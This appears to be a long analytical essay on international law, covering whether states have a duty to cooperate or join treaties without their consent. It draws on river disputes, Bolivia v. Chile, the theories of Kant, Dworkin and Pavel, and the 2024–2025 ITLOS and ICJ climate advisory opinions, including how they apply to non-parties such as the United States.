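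Two features of the case limit its use against a holdout. France's scheme returned all the water, so the tribunal was not ruling on a project that caused serious damage. The parties had also accepted a treaty on the subject, and the arbitrators called the reality of obligations to negotiate "incontestable" when discussing obligations that states had undertaken. A voluntarist can therefore read the whole award as resting on consent.

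The paper treats the award as evidence of a customary rule that applies without a treaty, and later practice on rivers mostly supports this. The 1997 convention includes duties to share information, consult and negotiate. The General Assembly adopted it by 103 votes to three, with China, Turkey and Burundi, all upstream on major rivers, voting against. China controls the headwaters of the Mekong, on which five other countries depend, so it is the state that the duty to negotiate would most need to restrain. Its vote gives it some basis for arguing that it objected to that duty, although one vote against a whole convention is not a clear objection to a particular part of it.

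### Cooperating without joining

The reasoning behind the duty to cooperate also limits it. In a 1907 dispute between Kansas and Colorado over the Arkansas River, which the authors cite with approval, the US Supreme Court said that each state was "bound to yield its own views to none" of the others. If a hundred countries could draft a treaty and then oblige another to accept it, they would be judges in their own cause, as the United States was under Harmon's doctrine. At Lake Lanoux, Spain wanted only a veto over one hydroelectric scheme. A duty to join would go much further, requiring a government to accept a whole set of rules that others had written.

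Criddle and Fox-Decent test the thesis on the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on climate change, which President Trump announced in 2017. They concede that the United States might not have to stay in that particular agreement. What they deny is that a government may abandon multilateral engagement on climate altogether. They think the duty to cooperate binds a state independently of the treaty and so survives its withdrawal. (Three international courts have since recognised such a duty for climate change.)

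The thesis leaves open how much engagement would be enough. When the United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement, it stayed in the 1992 climate convention on which the agreement builds, so it kept a seat in the wider negotiations. It rejoined the agreement in 2021 and left again in January 2026. That same month Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 convention. Leaving the convention looks much more like the conduct that the thesis forbids, but his government could still offer to discuss emissions directly with China or the EU. It is unclear whether bilateral talks would satisfy a duty owed to every country affected by the climate.

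The law of the sea provides a similar example. In June 2023, after more than a decade of negotiations, UN members adopted a treaty to protect marine life on the high seas. The authors say that in negotiating it states were carrying out a long-standing legal obligation to cooperate. Yet the duty to take part in drafting the treaty did not oblige any government to accept the result, and each still had to decide whether to ratify it.

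A legal duty to cooperate can leave disputes unresolved, as the Nile shows. Eleven countries share the river's basin, and Egypt relies on colonial-era treaties and long use to claim more than 55 percent of the annual flow. In 2010 the basin's countries produced a framework agreement on equitable use. Upstream countries such as Ethiopia, Kenya and Uganda support it, but Egypt, Sudan, Eritrea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have not joined. The agreement entered into force in 2024, and Egypt says it is not bound by it.

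On this argument, Egypt must keep negotiating with its neighbours about the Nile's water but need not sign their agreement. Ethiopia owes Egypt the same duty, but it completed a huge dam on the Blue Nile in 2025 after more than a decade of talks had failed to produce a settlement. Each government blamed the other. Without a court that both accept, nobody can authoritatively say which of them negotiated in bad faith.

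A duty to cooperate could come close to a duty to join if a treaty body were the only place where states discussed a subject, because a government that stayed away would be refusing to talk at all. It could usually remedy this by attending as an observer or proposing an alternative. The duty to cooperate would still be of some use to a regime's members, who could demand explanations from a holdout, ask for information about its plans, and describe a flat refusal as a breach of law rather than a policy they disliked.

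### *Bolivia v. Chile*

In October 2018, six months before the article appeared, the International Court of Justice decided a case about this kind of duty. Bolivia had lost its coastline to Chile in a war that began in 1879. In a 1904 peace treaty, Bolivia accepted the new border and Chile granted it permanent free commercial transit to Pacific ports. The two governments discussed a Bolivian outlet to the sea on and off over the next century but never reached a settlement. In 2013 Bolivia asked the court to declare that Chile had to negotiate in good faith towards an agreement giving Bolivia fully sovereign access to the ocean.

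Bolivia had to show only that Chile was obliged to negotiate with the aim of giving it a port. It did not ask the judges to award it one, and they had said at an earlier stage that they could not decide in advance how any negotiation should end. Its lawyers relied on diplomatic notes, ministers' statements, the UN Charter and resolutions of the Organization of American States. They also argued that so many offers to talk had given Bolivia a legitimate expectation, and that all the documents together created an obligation even if no single one did.

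The court ruled against Bolivia by twelve votes to three. It said that states are free to start and end negotiations, and that a duty to negotiate needs the same kind of proof as any other legal obligation. Chile had been willing to talk at various times, but it had not bound itself to do so. The Charter's rule on peaceful settlement did not oblige Chile to negotiate either, because it prescribes no particular method. The judges added that their decision did not prevent the two countries from continuing their dialogue.

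The judgment makes sense as policy, because governments would be more reluctant to start talks if holding them created a duty to continue. That would apply to the new dialogue on AI between the United States and China as much as to an old border dispute.

It is harder to say how much the case weakens the thesis, which the 2019 article examines against it. The outcome is reasonably consistent with the thesis. The 1904 treaty settled who owns the coast, so Chile has exclusive authority there, and none of the four categories plainly covers a claim to take part of it back. A dispute over how Bolivian goods cross Chilean territory would be different, because Bolivia has transit rights that it cannot use without Chile's cooperation.

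The court's reasoning gives the argument less support. The judges looked for an agreement, a binding declaration or some other recognised source, and did not ask whether equality between Chile and landlocked Bolivia required negotiations. A voluntarist will say that this is how courts find duties to negotiate. Defenders of the argument can answer with the 1969 seabed judgment, in which the same court ordered negotiations that West Germany had not promised by treaty. The two decisions are compatible if the duty depends on an unresolved overlap of legal rights, which existed in the North Sea but not on the Chilean coast. A duty limited in this way would not extend to every matter of common concern.

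### Whether states behave as if they had the duty

The authors claim to describe an existing practice, so it matters whether governments act as if cooperation were mandatory. Governments' record on rivers is mixed. The authors praise the 1960 Indus treaty between India and Pakistan, which survived three wars. In April 2025, after gunmen killed tourists in Kashmir, India announced that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance". Arbitrators in a pending case ruled that India's announcement did not remove their authority to hear it, and India refused to recognise the arbitrators.

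States acting alone have also sometimes created new law. In September 1945 President Truman claimed the natural resources of the seabed off the American coast, well beyond the three miles of sea that states then controlled. Chile and Peru followed in 1947 with claims reaching 200 miles. These claims upset the accepted law, and a voluntarist could say that law normally changes this way, with one state acting, others copying it, and the objectors giving up. Those who argue that cooperation is mandatory would stress that the resulting confusion led the United Nations to convene a conference in 1958. States did settle the form of the new rules by negotiation, but the coastal states had made their claims beforehand and kept much of what they had taken.

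Cooperation can do harm. Since the early 1990s, the countries along the Mekong have worked together to attract investment and build more than 300 hydroelectric dams. The dams hold back silt needed by the rice farms and fisheries that feed over sixty million people in the basin. The paper acknowledges this harm but recommends more cooperation, with proper regard for the environment. The paper is probably right that no single country could repair the damage. But governments that consult regularly and agree to keep building may already meet much of the procedural requirement, even though the people who lose their fish are not parties to the talks.

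The book also describes an older dispute over the fur seals of the North Pacific. In the 1880s Canadian ships were killing so many seals at sea that the herd seemed likely to disappear, and the United States began seizing the ships. An arbitral tribunal held in 1893 that the United States had no right to protect the seals beyond three miles from its shores. But Britain, acting for Canada, and the United States had agreed that the tribunal could write rules for both of them if the American claim failed. The arbitrators closed a sixty-mile zone around the seals' breeding islands to hunting and banned hunting at sea in early summer.

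These rules bound only the two governments that had gone to arbitration, and Japanese ships kept hunting, so the paper is too generous in crediting the rules with saving the herd. The herd went on shrinking until 1911, when Japan joined the United States, Britain and Russia in a treaty that banned hunting seals at sea. In return, Japan and Canada were each to receive 15 percent of the skins that the Americans took on land.

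## Moral arguments for and against binding states without their consent

The other governments in the 1911 fur seal treaty had no way to bind Japan against its will, so they secured its agreement by giving it a share of the skins. Whether states should have to compensate another state for its agreement is a moral question that existing law doesn't settle.

### What consent protects

The usual defence of consent starts from self-determination. If a country's people are entitled to govern themselves, foreign governments should not write their laws. Pavel (2025) sets out this defence in *The ethics of state consent to international law* before criticising it. She holds that a state's independence, unlike a person's, is valuable only because it lets citizens make collective decisions and protects their rights. Consent also prevents other governments from paternalistically imposing a rule on a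 country because they believe it would benefit the people there.

This defence is weaker when a government does not act for its people. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in 2019, after the court's prosecutor had begun examining thousands of killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs. The withdrawal did nothing for the victims' Filipino families. The court kept its authority over crimes committed while the country was a member, and Duterte was in its custody by March 2025. Pavel still thinks that international law should generally respect the independence of authoritarian states, because their citizens may one day govern themselves, but she makes an exception for governments that commit large-scale abuses.

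Consent may also protect weak states. The legal theorist Samantha Besson, whom Pavel quotes, argues that it gives small states a way to resist domination by large states and coalitions. Even a country with little military or economic power can decline to sign a treaty.

Disagreement about justice is another reason to require consent. Two governments can accept that greenhouse gas emissions must fall and still disagree in good faith about who should cut them. One may count everything a country has emitted since 1850, and the other only what it emits per person today. If a majority imposed its own answer, it would be judging its own case. A critic can reply that citizens also disagree about justice, yet settle the matter by voting, without giving each person a veto. But a vote among states is a poor substitute for a democratic vote, because states differ so much in population. The 97 least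 populous UN members are a majority of its 193, yet they contain well under a tenth of the world's people.

Lastly, states may be more likely to obey rules they have accepted, which matters in a system with so little enforcement. Guzman replies that a high rate of compliance is worth little in itself. States would comply perfectly with a law requiring people to breathe, though it would change nothing. Armies often break the law against war crimes, but that law is worth having if it prevents some of them.

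Helfer (2008), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, argues that the effect of imposing a rule on compliance depends on the problem. Too few states may take part if they can refuse a rule, while imposing it brings in more states but may lead more of them to break it. Using examples from terrorism, the environment and human rights, Helfer finds that this trade-off disappears in some cases, because each state does best by complying whatever the others do. For example, a country that would lose access to foreign banks if it let terrorists move money has a reason to police its own banks even if its neighbours do not. In other cases a state still gains by cheating, and imposing the rule does not change that. The compliance argument for requiring consent is therefore strong only on some subjects.

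### The cost of a veto

Guzman's main complaint about unanimity is that it favours the status quo. Suppose one country's factories pollute another. Stricter controls would cost the polluting country $60 million a year and bring it $20 million in benefits, while its neighbour would gain $70 million. Together the two would be $30 million better off, but the polluter would lose $40 million, so it refuses.

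Economists call a change a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the winners gain more than the losers lose. They call it a Pareto improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses. The pollution controls would be a Kaldor-Hicks improvement but not a Pareto improvement, and when every state must consent, only Pareto improvements can pass.

The neighbour could solve the problem by paying the polluter between $40 million and $70 million a year, which would leave both better off. In principle, suitable payments can turn any Kaldor-Hicks improvement into a Pareto improvement. But bargaining gets much harder as the number of states grows. Twenty-three states negotiated the original trade agreement after the Second World War. The World Trade Organization had 153 members when Guzman wrote, and the talks it had launched in 2001 had all but failed.

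Some benefits also reach every state, including those that did nothing to produce them. A government can enjoy a stable climate or healthy fish stocks while others do the work of protecting them, so it has a reason to contribute less than its share. If a regime needs every state to join, a state that would gain from it can still refuse until the others offer it more.

A right to refuse agreements does not fully protect states from what others agree to. Guzman's example is the oil exporters' cartel, OPEC. Its members have all consented to its practices and profit from them, while most other countries pay more for oil and have no say. The consent rule allows this, yet it prevents the importers from imposing a fair price on the exporters.

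Guzman wants international organisations to issue more recommendations and codes of conduct without waiting for every member to agree, and governments to put more pressure on reluctant states to follow them. States could still ignore this "soft law", but they would face worse political consequences for doing so. He does not propose treaties that bind non-parties, and he considers a world legislature utopian, partly because states would have to consent to creating it.

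Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, gives a reason to worry about this remedy. He examined competition law, climate change and terrorist financing to see whether states were moving away from consent as the need for global public goods grew. He found that treaty law had kept much of its consensual character, but that governments increasingly bypassed it through informal bodies and unilateral action, often with a clear hierarchy among states. For example, the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing without a treaty. It also lists countries whose controls it considers inadequate, including some non-members, and foreign banks then become wary of dealing with them.

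Krisch thinks most states lose influence when states can be bound without their consent, and only the most powerful gain. Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment on Nico Krisch, "The Decay of Consent"* (2014), doubt that weak states had so much to lose. They think consent never seriously hindered powerful states and was often a formality for the others. They quote the lawyer Joseph Weiler, who compares a weak state's consent to clicking "I Agree" on the terms of new software: "One cannot afford to be out, and one cannot afford to leave." In their view, powerful governments can no longer hide behind this formality, so they have to give reasons for their policies and let others be heard. Benvenisti and Downs suspect that such procedural rights will protect weak states better than consent did, but Krisch thinks these rights do little to make up for the lost influence.

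Weiler's comparison is fair for a single small country facing a regime it cannot do without. It seems less fair when weak countries refuse together. Trade talks in Cancún collapsed in 2003 after developing countries rejected richer members' offers on farm subsidies and their demands on investment. A right to be heard would not have been enough to stop that deal.

### Kant on forcing states to join

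Pavel argues that an unlimited right of refusal weakens the sovereignty it is supposed to protect, because a state is only independent if other states respect its independence. If each government decides for itself what it owes the others, no country's borders or rights are secure.

One of her examples is the Vienna Convention's procedure for settling disputes over whether a treaty is invalid. A weak state that had signed a treaty under threat would need such a procedure. But more states, including China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, have opted out of it than out of any other part of the convention. These states used their own freedom to withhold consent in a way that made other states' consent less secure.

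Her argument takes its structure from Immanuel Kant's account of why individuals need a state. Without public law, he thought, even well-meaning neighbours face three problems. They disagree about what belongs to whom. If one enforces her own view, she coerces the others without authority. And nobody is obliged to leave a neighbour's property alone without assurance that the neighbour will do the same. Kant held that only shared institutions can solve these problems, so people may force one another into a civil condition, meaning life under common laws and courts. In his view, a man who insists on staying outside it threatens those around him, even if he never attacks anyone.

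Pavel thinks states face the same three problems. Kant agreed that states ought to leave their lawless condition, but he denied that they may force each other out of it. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he proposed a federation that states would join freely and that could not coerce them. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he added that its members could dissolve it at any time. His stated reason is that a state already has a lawful constitution at home. Unlike individuals in a state of nature, it has a legal order to lose, so outsiders may not force it into a wider one that fits their own idea of what is right.

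Scholars disagree about whether this was his real reason, and whether it is a good one. Kant also wrote that reason requires a world republic with coercive laws, and that he offered a league as a substitute because states do not want the republic. He also feared that a world government would become a despotism and then collapse into anarchy. In an essay marking two hundred years of *Perpetual Peace*, Jürgen Habermas objected that a league without legal force relies on governments' moral resolve, which is unlikely to last when their interests conflict.

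Others think Kant's position is consistent. Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), reads the voluntary league as a step towards a world federation with real powers. On her reading, states have to join freely because forcing them in would override their peoples' self-government and could destroy a just constitution. Katrin Flikschuh argues in *Kant's Sovereignty Dilemma* (2010) that compulsion conflicts with Kant's concept of a sovereign. Kant thought a state must be the supreme authority over its people, and it would no longer be supreme if outsiders could lawfully coerce it.

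Arthur Ripstein argues in *Force and Freedom* (2009) that states lack the reason individuals have to enter a civil condition. Individuals acquire property and need law to settle who owns what. But in his view a state's territory belongs to it roughly as a body belongs to a person, so states need a way to resolve disputes but not a world government.

How one reads Kant affects what other states may do about a holdout. If Kant was only making a concession to politics, the holdout has no moral protection, and the others merely lack the means to compel it. On Kleingeld's reading, a self-governing people has a stronger claim to be left alone than a dictator has. Ripstein's reading seems to protect a state least when it uses things outside any territory, such as fish on the high seas, because states take these much as people acquire property.

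All these readings concern whether states may be forced under a common power. A limit on the catch of one species is a much smaller imposition, and Kant's reason for leaving states alone does not obviously rule it out. Relatedly, Pavel denies that shared rules require a world state. Every country has joined the ozone treaties, and nearly all comply, without a world government to enforce them.

### What governments owe their own citizens

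Ronald Dworkin, the American legal philosopher, defended a duty that comes much closer to a duty to join. In *A New Philosophy for International Law* (2013), he argues that a government must justify coercing its citizens, and that part of what it imposes on them is the state system. That system divides the world into separate powers and lets each do largely as it likes. It leaves people exposed to tyranny at home and invasion from abroad, and it prevents governments from dealing with shared dangers such as climate change. Dworkin concludes that every government has a duty to reduce these defects, which includes accepting limits on its own power if others will accept them too.

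This does not determine which limits a government should accept, since many different treaties might help. Dworkin answers with a principle of salience. If a significant number of states with a significant population have agreed on a code of practice, other states have at least a prima facie duty to adopt it, meaning one that stronger reasons can outweigh. The duty applies only if wider adoption would make both the adopting state and the international order more legitimate.

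The principle gives an advantage to whoever writes a code first. A large group of states could choose terms that suit its members, and other states would then have a reason to adopt those terms because they already exist. The condition about legitimacy is supposed to prevent this, but under Dworkin's theory somebody must decide whether a code meets it. He imagined a court with authority over every nation. Without one, the group that wrote the code and the state that rejects it will each decide for itself.

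Pavel's earlier book, *Divided Sovereignty* (2015), argues for a similar reason that states have limited freedom to stay outside certain institutions. Sovereign power belongs to the citizens, who may divide it between their own state and international bodies. They have good reason to want protection in case their government turns on them, and a body such as the International Criminal Court can provide it. A government that refuses to join therefore cannot simply appeal to self-determination, because its citizens lose that protection. This argument is strongest for institutions that protect people from mass atrocities. It gives much less support to compulsory membership of a body that allocates fish stocks or money, since a government may refuse to join for its citizens' sake.

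In the 2025 article, Pavel extends her proposals beyond atrocities. She wants a new version of the Vienna Convention that would let a majority or supermajority of states decide some subjects without each state's consent, including climate change, the management of global commons and the use of force. At first the new rules would bind only the states that signed, but she expects them to become customary law for everyone later. Persistent objectors would still be exempt, and the most determined holdouts would be the most likely to object.

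She points out that majority voting already works in some regimes, such as the International Whaling Commission. But the commission's decisions bind only its members, and a member that formally objects to a new catch limit in time is not bound by it. Norway still hunts whales commercially under such an objection.

### Two holdouts

Imagine that sixty states agree to limit the catch of a declining tuna stock on the high seas and divide the permitted catch according to how much each country has caught in the past. A rich state with a large fleet helped draft the treaty. It accepts that the stock needs protection and would gain from the treaty as written, but it refuses to join unless the others raise its quota by a fifth. A poor coastal state had no part in the drafting. It had been hoping to build a fleet, but it has only a few boats, so it would receive almost no quota.

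Efficiency would justify binding states without their consent if total gains exceed total losses. The Kaldor-Hicks test adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them, so a dollar lost by a fishing village counts the same as a dollar gained by a canning company. The winners must be able to compensate the losers, but they don't have to do so. Guzman is right that requiring unanimity blocks many useful rules. But efficiency alone would allow rich countries to impose a treaty that made poor countries poorer.

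The objection to strategic refusal applies only to the rich state. If the others bound it to the existing terms, it would lose a bargaining advantage but still be better off than without a treaty. The poor state, by contrast, refuses because the treaty would make permanent a division of the catch that reflects who could afford ships fifty years ago.

The rich state might sincerely think that its quota is unfair, and offering arbitration is one way to find out. If it rejects both the quota and any impartial ruling on it, it is insisting on judging its own case. It also cannot complain that others decided without it, because it was present when they decided.

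Pavel gives two grounds for discounting a state's dissent. The first is that the state is unwilling to help make shared rules. This may describe the rich state, but it does not describe a country that nobody invited to take part. The second is that too few states support the dissenter's alternative for it to be feasible. This ground could easily be used to dismiss the poor state's objection just because that state was outnumbered.

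Her own account of majority rule explains why that would be unfair. When only white men with property could vote, she notes, majorities regularly ignored everyone else's interests, and majorities of states would do the same without secure rights and fair representation for weak countries. Dworkin's condition supports the same conclusion, because a government is unlikely to become more legitimate in its citizens' eyes by signing away a fishery they depend on.

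The harm argument is also stronger against the rich state, because its large fleet does much more damage than the poor state's few small boats. This could change if foreign companies registered their ships in the poor state to escape the limit. The other countries would then have a good reason to act against those ships, but not to deny the poor state's own fishermen a fair share.

The complaint about exclusion has a long history. Guzman observes that a few European states developed most of the rules on how customary law forms, and that new states have to accept those rules at independence. But a state's absence from the drafting does not excuse it from every rule. A country that gained independence in 1960 had no part in making slavery illegal, but it cannot fairly object to the ban, because any fair negotiation would have produced one. In the tuna case, the same reasoning supports an overall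 limit on the catch, which the poor state needs as much as anyone, but not the quotas, which a fair negotiation could well have set differently.

Even if the poor state signed, that might not answer its complaint. Guzman gives two readings of how developing countries came to accept the World Trade Organization's rules on patents and copyright. On the first, they exchanged stronger protection for better access to rich markets, and both sides gained. On the second, rich countries made the rules a condition of joining the organisation that was replacing the old trading system, so a country that refused could not keep what it already had. Developing countries consented in either case, but on the second reading they may have ended up worse off than before.

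The ozone regime gives poor countries more influence over its rules without letting any one state block a change to hold out for better terms. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the regime already covers. Since an amendment agreed in 1990, that majority has had to include most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting, so the rich countries cannot impose a change on the poor.

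## Climate law and states outside the climate treaties

Climate change raises the question of what a state outside a treaty owes the states inside it. The question doesn't arise for the ozone treaties, because every country belongs to them. The UN's framework convention of 1992 set the general aim of preventing dangerous climate change. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave rich countries emission limits, the last of which ended in 2020. The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires each party to set its own target and report on it. The United States, Iran, Libya and Yemen are outside the Paris Agreement.

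In 2024 and 2025 two international courts issued advisory opinions on what states must do about climate change. In an advisory opinion, a court answers a legal question without deciding a lawsuit between particular states.

### The law of the sea tribunal

Small island states were the first to ask, through a commission on climate change and international law that Tuvalu and Antigua and Barbuda founded in 2021. In December 2022 the commission put two questions to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court in Hamburg that interprets the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It asked what the convention requires its parties to do about warming seas, rising sea levels and ocean acidification.

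The convention does not mention climate change, but it obliges parties to prevent, reduce and control marine pollution. On 21 May 2024 the tribunal held unanimously that greenhouse gas emissions are pollution in this sense. The gases count as "substances" entering the sea and the heat they trap counts as "energy", according to Columbia Law School's climate law blog. The finding brought emissions under a treaty that had 169 parties, by Just Security's count.

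According to ITLOS's *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31* (2024), a press release that reproduces the judges' answers, parties must take all necessary measures to cut marine pollution from emissions. They must also cooperate "continuously, meaningfully and in good faith", including by helping to write international rules and standards, sharing research and data, and settling the scientific criteria for those rules. They must try to establish global rules, but the tribunal did not say that any state must accept a particular set.

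The judges also had to decide how this duty relates to the Paris Agreement. When two rules cover the same matter, the more specific one sometimes displaces the more general one, a principle called *lex specialis*. If the Paris Agreement were the specific rule on emissions, a state could satisfy the law of the sea just by complying with the agreement, which lets each government choose its own target. The tribunal held that the agreement is "not lex specialis to the Convention", as quoted in a commentary from Queen Mary University of London. The two treaties contain separate obligations, so a state can comply with one and still breach the other. However, the tribunal said that the Paris Agreement's goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C helps determine which measures are necessary.

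This reasoning also covers states that never joined the Paris Agreement. Yemen has not joined it but is a party to the 1982 law of the sea convention, so it has to cut emissions under that convention, and the Paris temperature goal helps define how far. This is consistent with the rule that treaties bind only the states that accept them, because Yemen accepted the convention. The tribunal applied the convention's obligations to a problem that few of its negotiators had in mind. The United States, Iran and Libya are not parties to the convention, so the opinion does not cover them.

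### The customary duties

The second opinion covers every state because it relies partly on customary law. The idea for it came from law students on a Pacific island in 2019, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). Vanuatu took up the idea, and in March 2023 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do to protect the climate and what follows if they fail. The judges' unanimous answer of 23 July 2025 is available as the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025).

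Some governments told the court that only the climate treaties applied, describing them as careful compromises that other rules should not upset. On that view, a state could end its climate obligations by leaving the treaties. The judges replied that a specific rule displaces a general one only if the two conflict or if the states that made the specific rule meant to exclude the general one. They found no conflict and no such intention, and noted that the treaties' preambles refer to other rules.

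The court then identified two customary duties. The older is the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, which goes back to a complaint by the United States that fumes from a Canadian smelter at Trail, British Columbia, were damaging farms in Washington state. In 1941 arbitrators held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury from fumes in another state.

Several governments argued that this duty covers only direct harm across a border, as at Trail, where the source of the pollution was known. Nobody can trace a flood in Bangladesh to one power station in Ohio. The judges answered that the court had already extended the duty to areas beyond any state's control in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. They added that many states can together create a serious risk, even if each one's contribution is insignificant alone.

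A state does not have to succeed in preventing the harm. It must act with due diligence, which means using "all the means at its disposal" to avoid it. For climate change, that includes:

- making and enforcing rules for public and private emitters;
- seeking out the scientific information needed to judge the risk;
- assessing the effects of major projects before they go ahead;
- notifying and consulting other states where this is necessary to prevent the risk.

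The more likely and serious the harm, the more a state has to do. The court called the standard for the climate "stringent" because the danger is well established. States are also responsible for failing to regulate private companies. A claimant would only have to show that the state had not taken reasonable steps to control an oil company's emissions, not that the company was acting for the state.

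The other duty is to cooperate. The court connected it to the duty to prevent harm, because states that act separately may achieve little. As evidence that the duty to cooperate is customary, the judges cited the UN Charter, a 1970 General Assembly declaration, the environmental declarations of Stockholm (1972) and Rio (1992), and state practice. The same court had refused to find a duty to negotiate in the Charter's general language on peaceful settlement in the dispute between Bolivia and Chile, but on climate it could also rely on half a century of environmental texts. This supports Criddle and Fox-Decent's view that a government leaving the Paris Agreement must still cooperate on climate, although they derive that duty from sovereign equality and the court did not.

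In *The "Duty To Cooperate"*, Caroline Foster, a law professor at the University of Auckland, calls this recognition of the duty a breakthrough. The duty requires governments to work towards concrete emission targets or a method for calculating each state's share, and they may not present their efforts as purely voluntary and beyond scrutiny. But the judges wrote that "States are not required to conclude treaties". They must make a good faith effort to reach some suitable form of collective action.

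In another passage of its opinion, the court seems to go further, treating the two customary duties as a legal standard for deciding whether existing treaties still serve their purpose and whether states must establish further treaty obligations. If the Paris Agreement were plainly failing, states might together be in breach for not replacing it. Even then, it would be hard to say which states were at fault, because no state has to accept any particular text.

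### What a non-party has to show

According to the court, if a party to the climate treaties complies with them fully and in good faith, this "suggests" that it also substantially complies with customary international law. A state outside one or more of the treaties has the same customary duties. It may "in certain instances" fulfil them by cooperating with the parties as a party would. If it does not cooperate in this way, it bears "the full burden" of showing that it complies with customary law by other means.

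Suppose a Pacific island state could sue two large emitters over their climate policies. The first belongs to the Paris Agreement, has set a demanding target and is doing its best to meet it, so the island state would have to explain why that is not enough. The second is outside the agreement, has no target and stays away from the talks. It could not cite the treaties in its defence and would need other evidence, such as strict domestic limits on emissions or serious agreements with its neighbours.

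A state that alleges a breach must normally prove it. When Argentina sued Uruguay over the pulp mills on their shared river, it argued that the precautionary approach, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, should put the burden of proof on Uruguay. The court rejected this argument. In *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, Foster wonders whether the judges were now signalling a possible reversal of the usual rule.

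The words "full burden" support that reading. On a narrower reading, a non-party does not get the favourable inference that a complying party enjoys, but the claimant must still make out a case. The narrower reading seems more likely, since the court gave no reason for abandoning such a basic rule and did not discuss the pulp mills judgment on this point. Even so, a government would be taking a risk if it came to court without evidence of its own.

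On either reading, a non-party can comply without joining. The treaties' formal requirements don't apply to it, so it need not register a target with the UN or let foreign experts review its progress. Other states would therefore get much less information from it than from a member, unless it chose to publish that information or had to defend itself in court.

Defenders of state consent could still object that this in effect binds non-parties to the treaties. In the 1969 seabed case, the court gave little weight to evidence that a treaty's members were following it, but in 2025 it said that states' general practice of following the climate treaties partly expresses what custom requires of non-parties.

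The two positions can be reconciled. The seabed case concerned whether a treaty had created a new customary rule. The duty to prevent harm already existed, and the court used the treaties only to determine how much care it requires. A judge might similarly consult an industry's safety code to decide whether a company that had never signed it was careless. The objection would be stronger if judges began to treat every departure from the treaties as carelessness, because non-parties would then have no real choice about how to comply.

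### The American withdrawals

The United States is the most important state this could apply to. Trump announced its first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in June 2017, but the agreement's notice rules delayed the exit until 4 November 2020. The country rejoined under Joe Biden on 19 February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026.

On 7 January 2026 he also ordered a withdrawal from the framework convention, in a memorandum covering 66 international bodies and agreements. The convention requires a year's notice, so the United States will remain a party, bound by its treaty obligations, until at least January 2027. Leaving the convention would complicate a return to the Paris Agreement, which is open only to the convention's parties. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and American lawyers disagree about whether a future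 president could rejoin without a new vote.

Foster concludes that customary law binds the United States on climate change even outside the Paris Agreement. In its defense, the United States could say that its emissions have fallen since the mid-2000s, largely because gas, wind and solar power replaced coal. This would be relevant, but due diligence concerns what a government does, and the Trump administration has been repealing federal limits on emissions. The United States would have even more trouble showing that it cooperates, because it sent no official delegation to the UN climate summit in Brazil in November 2025.

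The United States could also claim to be a persistent objector. This would be awkward, because it brought the complaint about the Trail smelter and benefited from the ruling. It would have to accept the duty for fumes that drift across a border but deny it for gases that mix throughout the atmosphere. That position is not absurd, since some governments took it before the court, but the judges said they were applying an existing duty to the climate. If they were right, it is now too late to object to that duty.

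### Limits on what the opinions can do

Neither opinion binds any state. The customary duties are binding, but a government can argue that the court misdescribed them. A lawyer who took part in the proceedings for a conservation organisation wrote in Just Security that the court's opinion carries "major persuasive legal weight". This is fair, because other courts are likely to follow a unanimous opinion from the UN's main judicial body, though the opinion has less influence over a government that stays out of court.

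The standard of care also varies with a state's capacity. A rich country with a well-funded administration must do more than a poor one, and a country's obligations grow with its economy. The court declined to base the standard on the usual division between developed and developing countries, so China could not rely on its developing-country status alone. Limited capacity is therefore a weak defence for the richest holdouts. But because the standard is flexible, it sets no numerical limit on a country's emissions, which makes it hard to prove that a government has fallen short unless it is doing very little.

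Remedies are limited too. The court held that states owe the whole international community the duty to prevent harm to the climate, so any state may complain of a breach. An uninjured state can demand an end to the breach, assurances that it will not recur, and reparation for the victims, but no reparation for itself. An injured state that wants compensation must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" connection between the unlawful conduct and its loss. The court thought states could show this for climate damage but acknowledged that the connection is weaker than with local pollution.

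On 20 May 2026, the General Assembly passed a resolution supporting the opinion by 141 votes to eight, with 28 abstentions (Volcovici 2026, *UN backs world court climate opinion; U.S. among few to oppose*). Nation Thailand lists the opponents as the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iran, Israel, Yemen, Liberia and Belarus. They include three of the four countries outside the Paris Agreement.

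The resolution does not bind states either. But Northeastern University School of Law notes that it affirms what governments believe the law requires of them, so it could serve as evidence of customary international law. According to IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change*, the Assembly welcomed the opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law". A future claimant could cite that phrase against any of the 141 states that voted for the resolution.

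The large majority of governments that endorsed the duties were more cautious about enforcement, and gave no UN body the job of determining who had broken them. The Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* (2026), an agency report, says that pressure from major emitters weakened the text. The campaign group Climate Rights International, in *UN: Flawed Resolution Affirms Landmark ICJ Climate Opinion* (2026), complains that the follow-up process rules out assessing whether states comply or determining who is responsible.

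### Other cross-border risks

Parts of the court's reasoning would apply to dangers other than climate change. One of its main precedents, the *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949, concerned mines in Albanian waters that had damaged British warships. The court held Albania responsible because it knew about the mines and gave no warning. It said that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. A government that ignored a laboratory's careless work with dangerous viruses might breach the same principle, whether or not it had joined a treaty on pandemics.

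The court's approach to private companies could also carry over, as could its view that many small contributions can add up to a serious risk, and the idea that a new treaty leaves older duties in place. For example, a state that rejects a treaty on space debris would still have whatever duties it already owed to other countries regarding their satellites.

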